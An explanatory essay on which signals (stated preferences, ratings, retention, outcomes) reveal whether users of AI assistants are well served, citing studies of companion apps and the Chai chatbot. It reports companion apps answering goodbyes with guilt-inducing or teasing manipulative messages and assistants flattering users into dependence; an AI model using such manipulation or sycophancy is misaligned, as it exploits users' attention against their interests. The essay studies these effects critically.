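Suppose A is worth 60 to a user and B is worth 70, but the effort of moving saved chats and learning a new product takes 15 off the value of B. The user stays with A, because 60 is more than 55, but would choose B if they were starting fresh. Switching is even harder for an employee whose company allows only A.

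*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of assistants built for particular tasks, advises against using retention as the main measure of performance. In customer support, frequent return visits may mean that the user's problem keeps coming back.

An assistant can also prolong use in ways that people resent. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model pose as a user and say goodbye 1,200 times to popular companion apps. The apps answered 37% of these goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty or hinted at a secret. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People don't usually say much after a goodbye, so even a large increase may mean only a few extra messages.

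These people kept talking out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The same tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it. A simple question about enjoyment could reveal dissatisfaction that was not apparent from the longer conversations.

Dependence is harder to detect by asking users, because a dependent user may sincerely praise the assistant. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions of flattering assistants. Some users compared their need for ChatGPT's validation to an addiction, while others said its affirmation helped them through trauma or isolation. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, but this is not an estimate of how common dependence is, because the researchers searched for posts about sycophancy.

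Behavioural measures can also disagree with one another. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) ran experiments on the companion app Chai. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and a second program picked the one most likely to produce a certain reaction. They tested three versions of this program on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared each with a chatbot without one.

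| Reaction the program aimed for | Conversation length | Users retained at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If Chai had judged the programs by conversation length, it would have chosen the one that retained the fewest users. The question of what users' behaviour reveals therefore has to specify which behaviour, because prolonging a conversation and bringing the user back a month later can require different replies.

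In the same experiments, users gave 84.3% of rated replies the maximum of four stars. A program designed to earn four stars did not detectably lengthen conversations, while programs designed to earn at least two or three stars lengthened them by 9% to 10%. Low ratings seem to have been more informative than top ones, perhaps because most users gave four stars to anything acceptable.

### Which signal answers which question

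A company can use all three signals if it decides what it wants to know before it looks at them.

| Question | Most useful signal | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| What should the assistant aim for? | Stated preferences | Show people the trade-offs, with example answers |
| Did users like the session? | A rating straight afterwards | Ask the same people again after weeks of use |
| Which of two assistants do people prefer? | A blind choice after trying both on their own task | Ask why they chose it |
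| Will people keep using it? | Return visits or renewed subscriptions | Ask whether they are glad to be using it |
| Are people better off? | An outcome measure | Include effects outside the session |

Stated preferences deserve the most weight on questions that a single session can't settle, such as whether an assistant should ever hide bad news, and less weight on length or layout, where people can judge an example more easily than a description. A choice between two assistants is the best guide to which one users would pick that day, but it can't show whether they will still be glad of their choice in a month.

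When the signals conflict, a follow-up question can often narrow down the reason. If ratings fall while use rises, the company can ask its heaviest users whether they want to use the assistant more, less or about the same. If many say "less", that suggests habit or dependence. If they say "about the same" but complain about the product, they more likely stay because switching is difficult. The company could test this by making it easy for a random half of users to move their saved conversations to a competitor, then comparing how many users leave in each half.
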